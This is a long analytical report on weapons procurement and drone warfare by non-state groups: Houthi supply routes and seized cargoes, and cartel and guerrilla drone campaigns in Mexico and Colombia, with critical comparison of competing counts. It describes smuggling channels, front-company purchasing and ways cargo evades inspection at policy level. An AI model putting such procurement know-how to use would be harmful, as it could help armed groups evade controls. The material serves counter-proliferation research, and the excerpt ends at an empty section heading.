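Most of the warning signs in the bulk trade were visible to distributors rather than manufacturers. The Chinese producer of the aluminium paste sold it to a chemical distributor in Istanbul, an ordinary customer, and only the distributor dealt with the phone shop. Conflict Armament Research therefore doubts that the big producers could have identified the two families even if they had shared information about suspicious purchases worldwide. The jet engine was an exception, because a specialist German supplier sold it directly to the till company and could see both the odd customer and the odd address.

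Governments can sometimes see a pattern that no single seller can. Turkey's recorded sorbitol exports to Syria rose from about 16.5 tonnes in 2014 to nearly 187 tonnes in 2015, and the two suspicious shipments made up around 40 per cent of the 2015 total. The study suggests that customs and trade departments should look for such jumps, particularly when trade in several precursors rises at once. This would help little with quadcopters, because a few extra sales would go unnoticed in the ordinary growth of a popular product.

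According to the study, no red flag, or even combination of red flags, proves that a deal is illicit. Some honest firms communicate only by email, and some pay contractors by cash transfer after each stage of work. A seller who asks about a red flag and gets a satisfactory answer can go ahead with the sale.

The investigators started with goods captured from Islamic State and worked backwards, so they know how these orders turned out but not how many harmless orders looked the same. A distributor can use their evidence to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how many false alarms to expect, which matters to a firm that has to pay someone to check them.

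Some sellers did grow suspicious at the time, including the suppliers who then left the camera-tracking project. A contractor exchanges specifications, messages and payments with a client, and so can notice several odd details before the work is finished. The Dubai shop's customers, by contrast, paid cash and took the drone away with them.

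## The Houthis, from smuggled weapons to local assembly, 2015 to 2026

The Houthi movement in Yemen is backed by Iran and imports drone parts by the container, whereas the Dubai shop sold quadcopters one at a time. The Houthis, who call themselves Ansar Allah, are a religious, political and armed movement from Yemen's far north. They seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014, and a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the UAE went to war against them the following year. They now govern north-western Yemen, where they run ports and collect taxes. A buyer with little money and no territory has few of these advantages, so it matters which parts of the Houthi programme depended on them.

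The fullest public account, covering events up to January 2026, is a study that Peter Salisbury and Henry Thompson led for the Century Foundation, a US think tank. The researchers drew on about 150 interviews with experts and confidential sources, including military and intelligence officials. They also used port statistics, satellite images and ship-tracking data, and built a database of more than 370 items seized from nearly 140 shipments that authorities stopped on land or at sea.

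The database includes only goods that were seized. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but the authorities have seized only five motors for them, all in one shipment in January 2024. Many of the officials interviewed work for governments that have fought the Houthis. The study is strong evidence of how goods reached Yemen by the routes it describes, but weaker evidence of how much arrived by each route.

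### From finished weapons to workshops

Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006. In January 2013 US and Yemeni naval forces stopped a dhow, a traditional wooden cargo boat, carrying rockets, portable air-defence systems and explosives. Its crew told UN investigators they had sailed from Iran. When the Houthis entered Sana'a in 2014, their own most advanced weapons were still anti-tank missiles. They took over the capital and the Yemeni army's Scud missiles, but had probably used up the missiles by mid-2017. From about 2018 they relied on missiles and drones of Iranian design.

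Signs of local production appeared at the same time. In 2018 Houthi media released propaganda films of workers making fibreglass moulds for drones. Yemeni security forces began to seize drone components in large quantities that year, which supports what the films showed. Arms experts also noticed that some recovered drones and missiles were less well made than earlier Iranian ones, which suggested that they were assembled in Yemen. In a 2020 dispatch, Conflict Armament Research found that the Houthis could make some drone parts but bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

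In the Century Foundation database, components and raw materials made up about 35 per cent of recorded interdictions by 2020 and more than 80 per cent of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. Of the 40 items seized between 2015 and 2018, 15 (37.5 per cent) came from Iran and two (5 per cent) from China. Between 2021 and 2025, Iran's share was 21 per cent and China's was 35 per cent. Because the early counts are small, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

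The researchers also measured night-time light at six sites where they think the Houthis make or store weapons. The light began to increase in 2020 and increased fastest between 2023 and 2025. This fits the account of growing production, but a busy warehouse would give off similar light.

The Houthis produce missile bodies, fuel and explosives but still need Iranian designs, guidance systems and motors. They can build a larger share of some simpler systems from imported components. The drones they assemble locally are mostly ones that others designed. An arms expert commissioned by the researchers found an Iranian counterpart for every major Houthi missile and aerial drone. The Sammad drones are a partial exception, because nobody had identified them in Iran's arsenal before the Houthis used them, but arms experts believe they are also Iranian designs.

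### From Saudi oil plants to Tel Aviv

By the Century Foundation's conservative count, the Houthis launched more than 1,000 rockets and missiles and more than 350 drone attacks on Yemeni and regional opponents before the Gaza war began in October 2023. Such counts are uncertain because both sides had reason to distort them. *The Missile War in Yemen* (2020), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, relied partly on Houthi media and on judgments about which claims to accept. International newspapers generally repeated statements from the Saudi-led coalition. Saudi radar data that UN experts saw in 2017 confirmed only some of the missile launches.

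The Houthis may not have carried out the best-known attack of this period. On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oilfield, and briefly cut the country's oil production by about half. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. UN experts concluded a few months later that the Houthis were unlikely to have launched the attack, because the weapons seemed to have approached from the north and probably lacked the range to come from Yemen. Because the launch site is still disputed, the attack is poor evidence of what the Houthis could do in 2019.

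The January 2022 attack on Abu Dhabi, which the Houthis claimed, is better evidence. Drones and missiles killed three people at a fuel depot. According to the Century Foundation researchers, cross-border attacks like this one helped persuade Saudi Arabia and the UAE to look for a way out of the war. The Houthis agreed to a truce later that year.

In late 2023 the Houthis began to attack merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, saying they were acting in support of Gaza. In two years they carried out more than 115 complex attacks on commercial and naval vessels. They used missiles, small boats and unmanned boats as well as drones. By July 2025 they had sunk four ships, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The attacks affected trade far more than the number of sinkings suggests. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 per cent, and the average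 price of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. The panel got these figures from governments and shipping companies.

On 19 July 2024 a Houthi drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed a man. The Israeli military said its operators had detected the drone but, through human error, had not treated it as a threat. Israel bombed the port of Hodeidah the next day. The Century Foundation puts the reach of Houthi drones at 2,600 kilometres. Tel Aviv is about 2,000 kilometres from northern Yemen in a straight line, so the higher figure probably describes an indirect route.

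Few of the weapons fired at Israel hit anything. The Israeli government told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles between September 2024 and early July 2025. It said Israel intercepted 57, 38 failed and four struck, which leaves two unexplained. These are one side's figures, but the Houthis' own are less believable. In July 2025 their leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks with missiles, drones and boats since November 2023. The Century Foundation's conservative totals imply about 450 missile and drone strikes over a slightly longer period.

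### Four supply routes and the people who work them

The Century Foundation researchers group the supply lines that they could verify into four channels.

| Channel | Main goods | People who handle them |
|---|---|---|
| By sea from Iran | Small arms, drones, missiles and their components | Iranian and Pakistani crews, Yemeni fishermen |
| Through the Horn of Africa, especially Djibouti and Somalia | Iranian components, light weapons, chemicals | Local and Yemeni traders, Somali and Djiboutian smugglers |
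| Commercial container shipping, mostly from China | Drone parts, telecommunications equipment, chemicals | Yemeni businessmen and freight companies in China |
| Overland from ports in the UAE and Oman | Small items such as guidance systems, some drone and missile parts | Trading companies, truck drivers |

The researchers regard the sea route from Iran as the busiest, but the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported that smugglers now mainly use land crossings, including two on the border with Oman. Omani officials told the panel that they guard the border strictly and X-ray exports. The authorities seldom intercept goods on the land route, so its share of the smuggling is hard to judge. Both accounts may be right for different months, since smugglers switch routes when one becomes difficult.

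A few senior Houthis, together with officers of Iran's Quds Force (the foreign branch of its Revolutionary Guards) and members of Hezbollah, plan what the programme needs and leave much of the buying and shipping to others. Yemeni businessmen in China order drone parts, and Yemeni-run freight companies there ship them among ordinary goods. Trading firms in Djibouti, Oman and the UAE import items and send them on for a fixed fee. Some of the drivers who carry the goods across Yemen are professional smugglers. Others ask for papers showing that a cargo is legitimate but never look inside, and some may have no idea what they are carrying.

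In 2023, authorities at Aden seized drone parts that a front company had bought from several Chinese manufacturers. None of the manufacturers would have seen the whole order. A freight company that consolidates goods from several sellers can see more of it, as can a customs officer with the full packing list. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on Ali al-Wazir and his businesses in China for procuring materials for Houthi weapons.

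Mixed cargo also makes it hard to establish who owns each item. In November 2024 Yemeni customs officers opened a container from China that supposedly held 592 cartons of school supplies for about 50 companies. They found undeclared electronics, including devices that receive ships' position signals. The man named as the recipient ran a shipping office in China and said he had been unable to verify the sender. Investigators identified the owner but had not caught him by the time the UN panel reported. Requiring freight companies to verify and record the sender of every package, and to refuse goods from anyone they cannot identify, would deal with this weakness.

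A distant buyer could imitate this division of labour more easily than any other part of the Houthi programme, because many of the people involved worked for a fee and some did not know the purpose. But the organisers chose many of them through family, tribal and business ties. According to the study, they also had "rescue teams" of well-connected tribesmen and lawyers who negotiated the release of smugglers and sued to recover seized containers. A Yemeni officer said that his forces made no arrests over most shipments because they depended on the same tribes for other work. Regular pay and political backing would make it easier for such forces to resist pressure from the tribes.

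### What the seized cargoes contained

In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni faction loyal to the recognised government, stopped a dhow on its way from Djibouti to a Houthi port. It carried about 750 tons of weapons, components and chemicals, the largest Iranian arms shipment to the Houthis on record. The cargo included at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than 50 seeker heads that help missiles find their targets, more than 100 drone engines, and an anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months earlier. The UN panel noted that there were also manuals in Farsi. Officials of the National Resistance Forces said that, according to the crew, the dhow had made the same journey 12 times in 18 months. Nobody has publicly established what the earlier cargoes were.

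The shipment contradicted some of the Houthis' claims about their own industry. They had said they shot down US Reaper drones with home-made missiles. Toomey (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the dhow carried Iranian surface-to-air missiles.

Officials at Aden intercepted dozens of shipments between July and October that year, including one of 44 containers. Besides drones and drone parts, the shipments contained machine tools, welding robots and equipment for making circuit boards. One ship from China had been bound for Hodeidah but docked in Aden because air strikes had damaged Hodeidah's port, according to Long War Journal's *Yemeni officials seize weapons sent to Houthis* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Forces Are Importing Drone Parts and Supplies From China* (2025) described five containers, declared as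 car parts, that held the equipment for a factory that could probably have made short- to medium-range drones. China's chargé d'affaires called reports that authorities had intercepted Chinese goods at the port "baseless rumors".

A smaller find suggests that the Houthis are also trying to extend the range of their drones. In August 2024 the National Resistance Forces seized a vessel carrying hundreds of commercial drones and some gas cylinders labelled as oxygen. Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) reported that papers packed with the cylinders were enough to show that they were hydrogen tanks for drones with fuel cells, which produce electricity from hydrogen. Such drones are quieter than petrol-driven ones and can reportedly fly at least three times as far as those with lithium batteries. This is the first known attempt by a non-state armed group to use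 the technology. The investigators did not find the fuel cells, without which the tanks cannot power a drone, and had no evidence that the Houthis had flown a hydrogen-powered drone.

Conflict Armament Research's *Powering the Houthis*, published in May 2026, analysed more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, many of them from the June 2025 dhow. Codes on the missile parts identified for the recipient which weapon each part belonged to, using Iran's names for the missiles rather than the Houthis'. AlTaher's *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* reported that the organisation's head of research called the packages "DIY kits". Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so the supply was recent.

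Investigators could link only about 5 per cent of the components to Iranian production. AlTaher wrote that the rest came from 16 other countries and territories, but the report's list, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, names Iran and 15 others, including China, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list records the headquarters of the companies whose marks appear on the parts, which may have been made elsewhere. The organisation has also established that some components in weapons it has documented are counterfeit. The list therefore does not establish that the other 95 per cent of the parts came from the countries it names.

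### Self-reliance or dependence on Iran

These findings have led to two readings of the Houthi programme. One, closer to the Century Foundation's view, is that the Houthis are becoming more self-reliant because they can buy parts and machines on world markets and assemble weapons at home. The other, closer to Conflict Armament Research's view, is that they still depend on Iran and mostly assemble what it sends. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the Century Foundation researchers accept that Iran is still essential for advanced weapons, and Conflict Armament Research accepts that assembly takes real skill.

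The Houthis' growing self-reliance explains the Chinese factory equipment, the rising share of raw materials and the rougher workmanship. It also helps explain why they recovered after air strikes on their stores and workshops. A group with trained technicians and a stock of ordinary parts can start again in another building without waiting for the next delivery of finished weapons.

The Houthis' dependence on Iran explains the Iranian names and the guidance parts, and how a missile could be on its way to Yemen within months of entering Iran's own arsenal. They could not have bought that cargo in ordinary markets.

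The low share of Iranian-made parts fits either self-reliance or dependence on Iran, because where a component was made is weak evidence of who obtained it. Most of the components came from companies outside Iran, but Conflict Armament Research has long found that Iran's own weapons are also full of foreign electronics. If a supplier linked to Iran bought the parts, sorted them and labelled them with Iranian names, the Houthis still depended on that supplier.

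The two organizations also used different samples. Conflict Armament Research examined cargoes seized at sea, mainly one dhow carrying Iranian systems. The Century Foundation counted seizures of every kind, including containers from China that reached Aden because ships could no longer dock with them at Hodeidah. The Houthis appear dependent on Iran when the evidence comes mainly from the dhow, but appear to be building their own industry when it comes mainly from the containers.

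In early 2020, UN experts found that new Houthi weapons had technical features similar to those of Iranian weapons but did not say whether Iran's government had delivered them, according to The News International's *Yemen’s Huthi rebels in possession of new arms*. A later UN report described a complex network of intermediaries that obtained critical components from companies in Europe and Asia, but it did not confirm direct Iranian involvement, as TRENDS MENA noted. Iran has denied supplying arms. The evidence of Iranian supply has become much stronger since then, largely because of the 2025 dhow.

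The Houthis' dependence on Iran varies by weapon. They are probably close to self-reliant in simple short- and medium-range drones, provided they can import engines and electronics. They still need Iran for advanced missiles. Long-range drones fall in between, combining Iranian designs and imported engines with a good deal of local work.

Iran's most important contribution may have been knowledge. Century Foundation researchers documented 30 to 40 Houthi operatives who received drone and missile training in Syria in 2023, and more than 70 technicians at a single session in Iraq in 2024. Estimates of the number of foreign advisers in Yemen range from dozens to more than 1,500, though the higher figure comes from the Houthis' Yemeni opponents. With this help, the Houthis could copy a design that already worked and ask people who knew it when something failed. Islamic State had workshops and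 purchased plans but no such teachers, and the jet engine it left behind probably never ran. A group without a sponsor could buy many of the same parts, but it would have to find expert help elsewhere or settle for much simpler aircraft.

### Why the embargo, sanctions and air strikes achieved little

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on named Houthi leaders and people acting for them in April 2015, and extended it to the whole group in February 2022. Its Panel of Experts on Yemen described widespread violations in 2025 but was poorly placed to investigate them. Its members started work three and a half months late, and the post of arms expert was empty throughout the period under review. The panel sent 87 official letters and was still waiting for 55 replies in mid-August. It asked repeatedly about the seizures but received detailed information on only one. It also found no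 record that any state had prosecuted those responsible. Sharing serial numbers and shipping papers promptly would take governments little effort and would give the panel leads to follow.

Inspection at sea has a similar weakness, because the UN mechanism that checks larger ships bound for Houthi ports cannot force them to stop. The mechanism has operated from Djibouti since 2016, and in May 2025 its inspectors found drones and drone parts in two of four containers from China. But at least five large cargo ships bypassed it and sailed directly from Iran to Houthi ports between October 2023 and May 2024, according to the Century Foundation study. UN experts want to strengthen the mechanism, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Panel of Experts Confirm Growing Houthi Threats in Yemen and Across Region*. The Century Foundation researchers would rather give inspections to a coalition of states with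 its own ships. Their argument is persuasive for ships that ignore the rules, but better scanning in Djibouti would help with the majority that comply.

Financial sanctions have had limited effect because the Houthis get most of their money from taxes, customs duties and the profits of companies they control. The UN panel judged that sanctions had not changed how the listed men behaved. The US designation of the group as a foreign terrorist organisation in early 2025 had more effect. Several banks planned to move from Sana'a to Aden, and shipping companies began to avoid Houthi ports.

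The United States then bombed the Houthis from March to May 2025. The UN panel's report gives the number of strikes as more than 800 in one passage and more than 1,000 in another. US officials claimed a large fall in missile and drone launches, but military experts from several countries told the panel the effect on Houthi capabilities was limited. The loss of weapons stores hurt the Houthis most. The strikes also killed drone operators and assembly workers, but enough people who knew how to build the weapons survived. Two months after the truce with the United States, the Houthis sank two ships in a week.

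Israeli and US air strikes on Hodeidah, together with the terrorist designation of the Houthis, also diverted cargo to Aden, where government customs officers could open it. Aden received 265 ships in the first half of 2025, up from 187 a year earlier, and its cargo volume rose by 38 per cent. Officials there were seeing goods that had previously gone elsewhere, so the wave of seizures is weak evidence that smuggling had increased. It is better evidence that inspection works when suspicious cargo has to pass through a port with willing inspectors.

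Cheap local policing has also worked. At al-Abr, a desert junction on the road from Oman, officers used to warn colleagues in neighbouring Marib about suspicious vehicles, which led to several large seizures of drone and missile parts. That cooperation collapsed after superiors replaced the officers who knew the area between 2020 and 2022 and soldiers went unpaid for months. The Century Foundation researchers name al-Abr as a chokepoint, along with two Omani border crossings, Djibouti and the ports of Aden, Hodeidah and Salif. They expect pressure on any one of these places to push smuggling elsewhere, and recommend acting on all of them together.

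They also argue that seizures have sometimes left the Houthis short of weapons. They cite pauses of a week to 11 days in the Red Sea attacks during 2024, and think it very likely that the Houthis had run out. This is possible, but the Houthis could equally have paused because they lacked suitable targets or had made a political decision, and the study has no record of Houthi stocks that would settle the question.

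### The Iran war and the supply line in 2026

The Houthis stopped their attacks on Israel and shipping in November 2025, after the ceasefire in Gaza. Within weeks, Saudi-backed and UAE-backed factions were fighting each other in southern and eastern Yemen, which left it unclear who would control the port of Aden. The Security Council renewed its financial and travel sanctions until November 2026 and asked its experts for a separate report on dual-use components, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2801* (2025).

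When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, the Houthis waited about a month before attacking Israel. After the April truce, they were largely restrained but threatened to resume attacks if the war resumed, according to The National's *More weapons less action what are the Houthis up to* (2026). They may have been saving weapons or protecting their own truce with Saudi Arabia, so their restraint is not good evidence of a shortage.

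The war did put the Iranian supply line under direct attack. Bandar Abbas, the port where much of the smuggling starts, came under sustained bombing in March. On 27 March Yemeni government forces stopped a vessel that had left there two weeks earlier, their third interception in under 20 days. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported that the vessel carried copper wire and medicines but no known missile parts. One such cargo does not show that weapons shipments had stopped. A long interruption would be the best test yet of the two readings, because if the workshops are self-reliant, they should keep producing drones while the supply of advanced missiles runs down. Existing stocks could hide the difference for some time, and no reliable public estimate of their size exists.

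## Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia, 2017 to 2026

Armed groups in Mexico and Colombia have built drone campaigns without a sponsor like Iran. They fund these with income from drugs, extortion and illegal mining, and get most of their drones from ordinary sellers. The Mexican groups are criminal organisations, usually called cartels. In Colombia, the main users of armed drones are the National Liberation Army (ELN), a left-wing guerrilla group, and factions of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) that kept fighting after the 2016 peace agreement. These groups are harder to classify because they also fight over cocaine routes and mines.

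### From surveillance to bombing in Michoacán

Mexican groups have flown drones since the early 2010s, mainly to smuggle goods and watch rival territory, according to *Looming & Lethal* (2024), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS. *Sistemas de aeronaves no tripuladas (UAS) con cargas explosivas* (2026), by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), dates the first armed criminal drones in Latin America to 2017. In July 2018 attackers used a drone to deliver two grenades to a house belonging to the security secretary of Baja California. Neither exploded, according to Mexican press reports collected by Small Wars Journal. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones, Mexican army says* (2023) is therefore wrong that drone bombs were unknown in Mexico before 2020, although regular bombing did start around then.

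It was concentrated in Michoacán, a western state where the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) was fighting an alliance of local gangs called Cárteles Unidos. In April 2021 the defence secretary said that criminal groups had attacked police and soldiers with explosive drones in at least three states. He cited a strike in the town of Aguililla that wounded two police officers, according to KEDT (2026), a Texas public broadcaster. By then the two sides in Michoacán were bombing each other from the air, according to The Watch's *Drug cartels’ drone operations grow more sophisticated*.

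Other groups followed, including La Nueva Familia Michoacana, which carried out 15 drone attacks in 72 hours in March 2024. That August the Mexican army acknowledged for the first time that drones had killed some of its soldiers, but it did not say how many or when, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed by cartel*.

In February 2026 Mexican special forces killed the CJNG's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes. Six months later a car bomb in Zacatecas injured 11 people, according to *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (Verza, 2026). If the authorities are right to blame the CJNG for the bomb, the cartel continued to use explosives after Oseguera's death.

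### Emptying villages and frightening officials

The CJNG bombed farming communities in Michoacán because its rivals came from the area and had local support that the cartel could not easily win over. Vanda Felbab-Brown argues in *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (Brookings, 2026) that the cartel used drones to make the land unusable, and drove out tens of thousands of people. It is hard to say how many of them left because of drones, since the same communities also faced gunfire and buried bombs.

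A smaller case in neighbouring Guerrero state shows how this worked. From May 2023 attackers repeatedly bombed and shot at El Caracol, a mountain village in an area that two groups were fighting over. The attacks killed two men and drove about 600 people from their homes for some days, a local human rights centre told El Economista (2023). Most houses had sheet-metal roofs, so those who stayed sheltered in the few concrete rooms. They ran short of food and medicine.

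Håvard Haugstvedt, who studied 44 drone incidents between 2017 and 2024, interprets attacks on places like El Caracol as deliberate messages about who controls an area. He found that cartels hit civilians and private property far more often than most armed groups do, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). This contrast holds for Islamic State, which bombed troops in Mosul, but less well for the Houthis, who attacked merchant ships. Haugstvedt also thinks the videos that cartels circulate matter almost as much as the explosions. Most of the incidents he studied took place in Michoacán and Guerrero, where groups compete for methamphetamine production and trafficking routes.

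The best-known attack on officials took place in Tijuana, on the US border. On the evening of 15 October 2025, three drones dropped improvised bombs into the car park of the state prosecutors' anti-kidnapping unit. The state attorney general said the attack damaged six vehicles and injured nobody, according to CBS News' *Drone attack hits prosecutor's office near U.S. border in Mexico*. She blamed organised crime but declined to name a group (Mexico News Daily, 2025). Bunker (2025), in *Anti-Kidnapping Unit of the Baja State Prosecutor’s Office in Tijuana Bombarded*, judged the CJNG the likely attacker, which fits the public evidence better than Felbab-Brown's unqualified attribution to the same group.

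The drones reached a heavily protected compound without anyone approaching the gate, and Felbab-Brown regards that demonstration as the attack's main achievement. The kind of target was not new, since attackers had thrown petrol bombs at vehicles at the prosecutors' offices in Tijuana a month earlier.

### Why the Mexican counts differ

Mexico's defence ministry recorded five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in part of 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Hybrid Violence in Mexico* (2026) dates the 260 attacks to the first half of 2023. The army announced that figure in August 2023, and a news report a year later gave it as a minimum for the whole of 2023. El Economista calculated an increase of 11.5 per cent, but it compared part of 2023 with all of 2022, so the real increase was almost certainly larger.

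The other large dataset comes from NCITE, a US government-funded counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) uses only public information. It reports 221 incidents in five years, according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), whereas the ministry had counted 600 in less than three.

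Much of this gap probably comes from who was reporting. Soldiers can record a bomb that falls on a remote hillside, but it enters a public dataset only if somebody publishes an account of it. The ministry may also have counted each bomb separately, even when one attack involved several. It released the figure of 260 alongside a count of 556 explosive devices found that year. Even the number of bombs in a well-known attack is uncertain. For the 72 hours in March 2024, the NCITE report gives more than 20 explosives, but Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), an account of a webinar by the same researchers, gives more than 40.

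Haugstvedt attributes 32 of his 44 incidents to the CJNG or La Familia Michoacana, while the NCITE researchers could attribute only 70 of their 221 to these groups. He probably kept the better-documented cases, in which the attacker is more often known. The NCITE researchers identified no group in 136 incidents, so the CJNG's 42 incidents are 19 per cent of their total but about half of those with a known attacker.

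Defence ministry records for 2025 give an even smaller figure of 16 attacks on army personnel with drones and improvised explosives, according to Particle.news' *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*. This figure excludes attacks on civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs, which are the cartels' most frequent targets.

All these totals are probably too low. Residents of some parts of Michoacán told reporters that drone attacks happened almost every day. At that rate, Michoacán alone would exceed the ministry's annual figure. The ministry's series is still the best evidence that attacks increased rapidly up to 2023, but the NCITE data are more useful for deaths and targets.

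### Why most attacks killed nobody

About one in eight incidents in the NCITE dataset (27 of 221) were fatal, and they killed 77 people. The true share is probably lower, because fatal incidents are more likely to make the news than those in which no one dies.

General Luis Cresencio Sandoval, then defence secretary, said in 2023 that the cartels made their explosive devices from commercial powder or explosives stolen from mines, and that the devices frequently failed to go off. Felbab-Brown notes that criminal groups still find it difficult to hit a precise target with drones. Small drones also carry small bombs, while a buried bomb can be much larger. One explosive device in Michoacán killed eight soldiers in 2025, equal to more than a tenth of the five-year drone toll. Sandoval said in 2024 that his troops still encountered far more roadside bombs than drone bombs.

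The attackers' purpose matters as much as their equipment. A cartel that wants to empty a village succeeds when the residents leave, whether or not a bomb hits anyone. The low death rate is therefore a poor measure both of how well the campaign worked and of what the same drones would do if the attacker wanted to kill as many people as possible.

### Colombia's campaign

Colombian groups began using drones in 2018, to watch coca fields near the Pacific port of Tumaco. The following year the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives there, the first documented case of an armed drone in the country. Attacks became common only in 2024. That June, drones began bombing El Plateado, a town in the south-western department of Cauca, and destroyed several houses. About 1,000 people later fled the surrounding countryside during fighting between the army and FARC dissidents who used drones,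 according to Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia’s conflict*.

UNMAS thinks the groups want to control the corridors they use for drug trafficking and illegal mining, and doubts that they expect to defeat the army. They choose different targets from the Mexican cartels. In the first five months of 2026, 72 of 121 attacks were against soldiers or police, 14 against homes and three against schools, according to the UN's *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026). Only seven of the attacks were in towns or cities.

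FARC dissidents carried out most of the early attacks, but the ELN is catching up. The Fundación Ideas para la Paz (FIP), a Bogotá think tank, counted 36 ELN attacks in 2025 and 132 in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). The article attributes 72 per cent of attacks to the largest dissident faction, led by Iván Mordisco, and 23 per cent to the ELN. Those shares fit FIP's total since 2023, but in 2026 alone the ELN's share was about 42 per cent. TVN's *Colombia registra una media de un ataque con drones explosivos al día* (2026) cites a defence ministry document that ranks the ELN first for the year, with 157 attacks to 102 by Mordisco's faction.

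Some attacks now involve many drones at once. In April 2026 attackers in Jamundí, near Cali, used at least 15 together and wounded two soldiers. The UN calls this a swarm, which it defines as connected drones under a single control centre. But flying at the same time doesn't show that the drones were connected, since several pilots could have flown them separately. Later that year at least 20 drones attacked a garrison in the Catatumbo region and killed three soldiers, according to a military source cited in Counter-IED Report's *Colombia*.

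### Colombian attack and casualty figures

The ministry's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover "effective" attacks, meaning those that struck a target or caused damage (Latin America Reports, *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*). The armed forces publish a separate series, which Blu Radio reported in *El 2026 marca un aumento de ataques con drones contra las FFMM* (2026). The Guardian (2026) gives figures from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide.

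| Who counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 61 | 333 | 358 (to November) |
| Armed forces | 108 | 158 | 173 (to 14 September) |
| ACLED | 38 | 149 | No comparable figure |
| FIP | Not separate | Not separate | 318 (to 1 October) |

The ministry probably changed its methods or coverage between 2024 and 2025, because its figure was lower than the armed forces' in the first year and more than twice as high in the second. A stricter definition, such as one that left out failed attacks, would have made it lower in both years. The 445 per cent increase that officials often quote is therefore doubtful. The armed forces' figures rose by 46 per cent and ACLED's nearly fourfold, so attacks certainly increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

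Some apparently separate totals may share a source. An intelligence report described in Blu Radio's *En 2026 ya van 25 ataques con drones explosivos* (2026) counted 419 attacks since the start of 2024, including 25 in early 2026. The other 394 exactly match the ministry's total for 2024 and 2025. The think tank FIP may also have relied on official data, since its figures imply nearly the same total, 398 attacks from 2023 to 2025.

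The ministry reported that attacks rose by 140 per cent between 7 August 2026, when President Abelardo de la Espriella took office, and 11 November, compared with the same weeks of 2025. But its totals for the two years imply that the daily rate rose by only about a quarter.

The ministry also reported about 9,000 attempted attacks in 2025 and said that jamming stopped roughly 96 per cent of them. The other 4 per cent would be 360 attacks, close to the 333 effective ones. Officials may therefore have credited jamming with stopping every drone that did no damage, including some that missed, crashed or were only being used for surveillance. Until the ministry explains how it identifies an attempted attack, the 96 per cent figure is a weak basis for judging how well jamming works.

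Casualty totals differ too. The armed forces counted 26 dead and 353 wounded among the security forces between January 2024 and mid-September 2026. By 1 October FIP had counted 25 dead soldiers and police, six dead civilians and 456 injured people. The UN found 21 deaths in the first five months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with FIP's 31 in almost three years. Drone deaths are difficult to count partly because groups often combine drones with other weapons, and each count has to include or exclude deaths from such attacks. In December 2025 the ELN allegedly attacked a base at Aguachica with drones and home-made mortars and killed at least six soldiers, according to Colombia Reports' *At least 6 soldiers killed in northern Colombia drone and mortar attack* (2025).

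In 2026, drones wounded far more Colombian soldiers than they killed. They caused 243 of the military's 439 injuries from attacks but only 13 of its 64 deaths, according to Infobae's *Este es el número de uniformados asesinados durante el 2026 por atentados* (2026). The count of 13 may be too low, because the armed forces had reported ten drone deaths in the security forces by mid-September, and two drone attacks in November killed seven more soldiers. Even 20 drone deaths would be fewer than the 23 from gun battles and other combat.

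### The helicopter in Antioquia

The deadliest incident that officials blamed on a drone probably had another cause. On 21 August 2025 an explosion destroyed a police Black Hawk helicopter at Amalfi, Antioquia, and killed 13 officers. AFP's *Two separate guerilla attacks kill 18 in Colombia* (2025) reported the next day that a drone had brought it down. In its 2026 study, UNMAS still left open whether the cause was a drone or explosives buried at the landing site.

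By then the Colombian broadcaster Noticias Caracol had released video from an officer's helmet camera. It shows a buried bomb exploding beside the helicopter as officers climb aboard, according to Infobae's *Revelan imágenes inéditas del atentado en Amalfi, Antioquia* (2026). Two informants told the FBI that the 36th Front, a FARC dissident unit, had buried bombs there two years earlier, according to Semana's *Revelan impactantes videos del ataque a helicóptero que dejó 13 policías muertos* (2026). The video is strong evidence that a buried bomb destroyed the helicopter, but the claim that bombs were planted two years earlier depends on unnamed informants.

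Drones still contributed to the loss. About half an hour after helicopters dropped off police to destroy coca plants, attackers fired on the officers and bombed them from drones. The attack wounded two officers, the group asked for air support, and a helicopter that came to collect them landed beside the buried bomb. It is not known whether the attackers used the drones to draw the helicopter in. The 13 deaths also affect the statistics, because the armed forces attribute only 16 deaths to drones in 2024 and 2025 together.

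### Where the drones and the skill came from

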